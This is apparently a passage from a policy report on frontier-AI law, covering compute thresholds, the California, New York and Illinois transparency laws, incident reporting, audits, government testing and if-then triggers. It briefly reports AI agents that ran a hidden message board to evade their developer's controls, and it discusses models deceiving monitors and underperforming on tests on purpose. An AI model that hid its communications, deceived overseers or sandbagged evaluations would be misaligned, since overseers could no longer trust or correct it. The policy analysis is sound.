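The most awkward example was o1-preview, which OpenAI released 17 days before the veto. OpenAI probably built it on GPT-4o, which by outside estimates took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The bill did not clearly count later reinforcement learning for a model that began below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from that February. So SB 1047 might have required a safety plan for GPT-4.5 but not for the better model that replaced it. DeepSeek's models, which Winter and Bullock cite, fell far below both thresholds.

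A fixed threshold also weakens as methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach the same level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take an eighth as much computation two years later. Across the range, it would take between a third and a twenty-eighth.

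How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If legislators fear something that no model has done before, they can reasonably watch the largest training runs, and the threshold would still have caught some of those, probably including xAI's Grok 3 in 2025. But if they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, because the ability remains just as dangerous as the compute needed to produce it falls.

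The bill partly addressed this. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computation figure every year by regulation. But the $100 million minimum was in the statute, so the agency could not have covered a cheap model like DeepSeek's by lowering the computation figure. That would have taken another bill, which California's legislature can pass within a year.

SB 1047's definition of a covered model would therefore have aged badly, but the same claim about its duties is much less convincing. A requirement to be able to shut a model down makes as much sense for o1 as for GPT-4.5. Supporters could have fixed most of the problem in 2024 by letting the agency change both numbers. SB 53, the transparency law that followed, counts later reinforcement learning toward the threshold.

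### What made some rules easier to correct

The table below applies Collingridge's test of a correctable decision to each case.

| Case | When the problem became clear | Harm in the meantime | What a correction required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embryo limit | From 2016, if it is a mistake at all | Research that scientists could not do | An Act of Parliament, not passed by autumn 2026 |
| Audio Home Recording Act | Within about seven years | Small | An Act of Congress, which nobody pushed for |
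| Spaceflight bar | Still in dispute | No passenger deaths by May 2025, but little progress on standards | Nothing, since the bar ends unless Congress extends it |
| EU AI Act | Before most duties applied | Later protection from unfair decisions | A Commission decision for the threshold, a new law for the deadlines |
| SB 1047 | Within months of the veto | None, because it never became law | A yearly agency update for computation, a new bill for the cost minimum |

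The 14-day embryo limit and the SB 1047 threshold of 10^26 operations are both simple numbers, but only the embryo limit has kept its meaning. An embryo on its fourteenth day is at the same stage in 2026 as it was in 1984, while developers can train a more capable model each year with the same 10^26 operations. A fixed limit lasts if what officials can measure stays tied to what they worry about, and nobody has yet found such a measurement for loss of control. For a distant AI danger, a legislature would do better to let an agency change the number.

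A simple numerical limit can also be harder to change because it is simple. The 14-day limit has become a promise to people who have moral doubts about embryo research, and extending it to 28 days might make them wonder whether the next limit will be 60. The Nuffield Council's review included a citizens' summit of more than 100 people and a series of community conversations. Parliament could pass the amendment quickly, but it would be harder to persuade the public that scientists are not simply moving the limit whenever they reach it.

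Delegated updating worked best for details that few people care about, like the list of research purposes in 2001. It is less suitable for decisions that voters want their representatives to make, and companies can lobby agencies as well as legislatures. Still, it would have fixed more of the problems in these five cases than any other method. It would not have helped with the embryo limit, where the number itself is the moral question, or the spaceflight bar, which exists to stop an agency from acting.

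### Whether expiry dates and planned reviews work

To try to keep a law from outliving its purpose, legislators often add a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it, or a review clause, which only requires someone to reassess it. The AI Act has review clauses, while the spaceflight bar has a sunset clause, whose history is discouraging.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. About three dozen American states passed similar laws within a few years. In *Sunset* (1990), a survey of these laws, Kearney found that roughly a dozen states had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took up a great deal of legislators' time and seldom closed an important agency. They did sometimes lead to useful changes in how an agency worked, which may be a fairer test of a review than whether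 it closed the agency.

In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) traced 183 rules from three federal agencies and found 462 later revisions, or about two and a half for each rule. Agencies made most of these changes without a deadline or any other formal requirement to look back, often because the regulated companies asked for them. This is good evidence that agencies do revise their rules, but little evidence about statutes such as the Audio Home Recording Act. The findings also suggest that corrections come more readily when a well-organised group wants them, so an AI rule that is too strict would probably attract attention sooner than one that is too weak.

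Sunset clauses have the same bias. The spaceflight bar survived seven expiry dates because the companies that wanted it were organised and could get a line added to a bill that had to pass. Companies that dislike a safety power, by contrast, could get rid of it by doing nothing. In July 2023 the American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because one senator's objection held up the renewal bill in the Senate, although the House of Representatives had passed it by 409 votes to 1.

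A power to stop dangerous AI releases that expires unless Congress renews it could lapse before it is needed. If the danger is thirty years away and the power lasts five years at a time, Congress would have to renew it about five times in the meantime, with no visible benefit and the industry opposed. The power would be more likely to survive that long if it continued unless Congress voted to end it, with a compulsory public review every five years. But it would also be harder to end if it turned out to be a mistake.

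## What the low-cost early measures have cost and delivered

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous often agree on a few early measures, mainly reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers and government testing. These are supposed to be cheap enough to be worth having even if a loss of control is thirty years away. Until recently nobody could check this, but three American states have now passed transparency laws, and Britain and the United States have had public testing institutes since 2023. The state laws make developers publish safety policies or report incidents, but leave them to decide what to release. The costs of these measures are now fairly clear, but the benefits are harder to judge, partly because the most sensitive information goes to officials in confidence.

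### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places the heavier duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk tests when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

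The law already covers the danger that people call distant. It counts evading human control as one of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. A company can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

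New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits that ban. It copies most of California's duties but creates a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer them.

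Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
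| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who pays for administration | The state | Large developers | Large developers |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), thinks the laws effectively set a national standard, since developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else.

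### What they cost

SB 53 costs California little. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year on eight lawyers, analysts and other staff. The estimate was based on the department reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services, so the actual cost may be somewhat different. The law also allows for planning a public computing cluster, at an estimated $2.5 million, if the legislature funds it.

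The earlier worked example assumed that capacity costs a hundredth as much each year as imposing effective control of AI today. Even if such control would cost only $10 billion, capacity would cost $100 million a year on that assumption, fifty times California's $2 million. But the example also assumed that capacity slows entrenchment, and eight officials reading company documents may slow it very little.

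Developers don't pay much either. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the duties were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. A company that publishes a system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) can use it to meet the release duty, so the law gets little new information from the most open companies. Its main use is to bring the others up to the same level and to make it an offence to mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

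The revenue threshold partly addresses LeCun's complaint that AI rules favour the largest companies, because those companies bear nearly all of this law's burden. The California legislature admitted in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might need to legislate again.

Fines are small too. For the smallest company with the heavier duties, California's maximum of $1 million is less than a day's revenue. In New York, a company that operates a frontier model without filing the required disclosure statement can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes. Companies will probably comply anyway, because being sued by a state attorney general over safety is embarrassing. But a company with a strong reason to hide something could easily afford the fine.

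### What a company has to report

Incident reporting matters most for a distant danger, because small failures may be the only warning of a large one. The three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly and in nearly identical words. If spies copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody or is catastrophic in some other way.

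Legislators changed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, including by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

The remaining, broader category covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this definition can be to apply. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether its agents' secret message board counted as deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. The exception probably wouldn't apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not a test of deception. A company's lawyers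 could still argue that the event fell outside the definition.

New York is in the best position to close this gap because its office can add reporting requirements by regulation, such as information about what happened after an incident. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions of a frontier model and its developers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft of the state's law let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

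### Whistleblowers and the power to ask questions

Whistleblower protection could reveal failures that a company decides not to report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If a worker shows that speaking out contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

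Only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents get these rights. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but this may matter less than it seems, because the state's general labour law already protects workers, including independent contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

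None of these protections costs much. California has not yet published how many people have used its protections, and the attorney general's first summary of employees' reports is due from January 2027.

The states mostly wait for companies to send them information, but the European Commission can demand it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can request documents, test a model itself and fine a developer that refuses or gives false answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, so ignoring the Commission would be far more expensive than ignoring California. The Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so its requests may improve its own decisions long before the public learns anything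 from them.

### What government testers have found

Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. It has since had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, started with much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024.

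Both have produced useful results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, though this was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

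These findings concern present risks, such as hacking and misuse, and provide little evidence about a loss of control decades away. But the testers are learning how to get access to unreleased models, how to protect secrets, and which results they can trust. The British institute can test companies' models only if the companies agree, because Parliament has not passed the promised bill. A company with a frightening model could therefore stop cooperating.

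### How a trigger works

A trigger, or if-then rule, is meant to give a government that power without restricting anyone too soon. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get such help from it.

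To turn this into law, legislators would first define the condition, here the ability to guide a novice. Next they would choose a measurement, perhaps a trial of whether people without training get further with the model than with a search engine. The measurement should give a warning somewhat before the model meets the condition, because the model may improve between tests. Then they would state the duty, for example that the developer may not release the model until independent testers have tried and failed to get round its safeguards. Finally, the law has to name in advance the person or agency that decides disputed cases.

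American states already use crude thresholds to decide when AI rules apply. In Illinois, a developer that passes 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue after the audit rules begin has 90 days before it must hire an auditor. Anyone with the company's records can check those numbers, but they are only loosely related to danger. A model's ability to make weapons or escape control is more closely related to danger but much harder to measure.

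Leicht's first objection is that any condition for triggering a rule will be either vague or so specific that developers can manipulate it. A vague condition, such as the judgement of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure what the law requires. With a specific one, developers might train a model to do well on the test, or have it do badly on purpose so that the rule never applies.

The best reply is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the duty applies unless tests can rule the ability out. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons, though it had not confirmed this. Under such a rule, a vague or weak test leads to more safeguards, so developers have a reason to pay for better ones. A poor score would exempt a developer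 only if outside testers were satisfied that the model had really tried. The drawback is that developers will become unable to rule out an ability some time before a model has it, so safe models will carry unnecessary restrictions in the meantime. The rule also depends on outside testers who can recognise a manipulated result, so a government can't adopt it before building the capacity to run it.

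SB 53 has already brought weak triggers into law. Many companies' frameworks contain if-then commitments, and California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own. The content of these commitments is still voluntary, so a company can rewrite a threshold that becomes inconvenient.

Leicht's other objection is political. Voters reward lawmakers for relieving a worry, and a rule that does nothing for years gives them no visible relief. He thinks small measures have a similar problem, because a politician who calls AI the riskiest technology ever and then offers minimal provisions looks unconvincing.

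Events since Leicht wrote count against this, at least for modest laws. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 53 by large majorities, and Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois's governor held a signing ceremony with lawmakers and advocates for a law whose main innovation doesn't take effect until 2028. Britain's 14-day embryo limit forbade something no one could yet do, and politicians still benefited from reassuring the public. So a legislature can take credit for a rule as soon as it passes, if people are worried enough at the time. Leicht is probably right that it is much harder to find someone to defend the rule, or update its tests, fifteen years later.

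### What changed minds in 2026

Opinion about AI risk shifted a great deal in 2026, but very little of the shift seems to have come from these measures. Amodei attributes it to Claude Mythos Preview, which his company chose to describe publicly. Amazon researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. The failure of OpenAI's controls came to light because there was a victim, and the attack on Britain's benefits system was newsworthy in itself.

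SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force, and California had not yet published any summary of incidents. Officials may have received alarming reports in confidence and acted on them without the public knowing, so it would be unfair to call the law a failure. But there is also little evidence that transparency laws caused the change of mood.

A company has a commercial reason to volunteer that its model is very good at finding software flaws, because customers want such a model, but no such reason to volunteer that its agents ran a hidden message board for months. Reporting duties are most valuable for events like the message board, which are also the most likely to give warning of a loss of control, but the narrow definition of an incident leaves many of them out. California's first summary will give some idea of whether the duty works. If it counts several incidents that journalists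 had never heard of, the law has added something. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that no incidents happened or that none met the definition.

### Whether capacity survives a long wait

A government that starts early has to keep its testers and inspectors competent until the danger arrives. The Biden administration announced the American institute in November 2023, and by June 2025 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward American competitiveness. That early change is not encouraging, but the institute kept working and found the ChatGPT agent flaws afterward. An agency can evidently keep its skills under a new government, though it may stop studying the risk it was founded to study.

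The Aviation Safety Reporting System has done better. NASA has run it since 1976 with FAA funding, collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It has received more than two million reports, so its staff have had work to do even without a disaster. An AI office that hears only about deaths and catastrophes might receive almost no reports for years, and legislators would then reasonably ask why they were paying for it. Including near misses would cost more, but it would give the office's staff regular practice, as would assigning them work on cyberattacks.

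New York and Illinois protect their offices from budget cuts in another way, by charging large developers to fund them. The fees are compulsory, so a company can't punish an office by withholding money. Still, an office funded by a handful of companies will hear from them often, and will probably hire from them and lose staff to them. Regulators are usually captured this way, gradually coming to see things as the industry does.

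The risk is greater for the Illinois auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids financial ties between auditor and developer and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and with so few companies to audit, an auditor that annoys one could lose a large share of its business the next year. The developer can also stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents, and the state receives only a redacted copy of their report. The audit checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with a poor framework may still pass.

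### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Independent audits are the clearest case of a small first step leading to a larger one. An early draft of SB 53 required them from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the date was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. To satisfy opponents, legislators then dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine by 90 percent. Just over nine months after California's governor signed the weakened bill, Illinois enacted a law requiring audits from 2028, two years earlier than the California draft. It could do this partly because California had already written and passed the rest of the law.

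In New York, by contrast, California's modest earlier law limited how strict New York's became, because companies could ask why New York needed anything more than California had. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, bringing them closer to California's. The amendment also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

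Disclosure also risks becoming a substitute for responsibility. A rival Illinois bill from February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could then have gained this protection mostly with documents it already publishes.

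Anthropic has moved in the direction that supporters of small steps hoped for, since it backed all three state laws and now wants binding federal rules. The steps have become somewhat larger, but none of these states has yet given an agency the power to stop a dangerous release, which is the step that people who want binding rules care about most.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three laws at once through pre-emption. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Leicht thinks the fight over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was closer than the Senate's 99–1 vote against it suggests.

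President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the order as a possible source of federal opposition to the Act. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on pressure, mainly lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. WTTW News's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling.

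The failure of one attempt at pre-emption is little assurance that state laws will last until a distant danger arrives. If each of the fifteen Congresses over thirty years had a 5 per cent chance of overriding those laws (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be about 54 per cent.

If Congress pre-empted the state laws, the loss would depend on what replaced them. With no replacement, companies would probably keep publishing frameworks and system cards, as they did before 2026, but the fines, confidential reports, protection for safety staff and Illinois audits would end. New York's new office would lose its purpose and then its experts. A federal law with equal or stronger duties would be an improvement, since it would cover every state and could draw on the government's own testers. All three states already allow companies to meet state incident-reporting duties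 through an equivalent federal rule, though Illinois accepts one only if it also requires independent audits. That condition protects the audits if a weak federal rule leaves state law in place, but not if Congress pre-empts the states outright, much as California and Illinois have barred their cities from regulating frontier AI.
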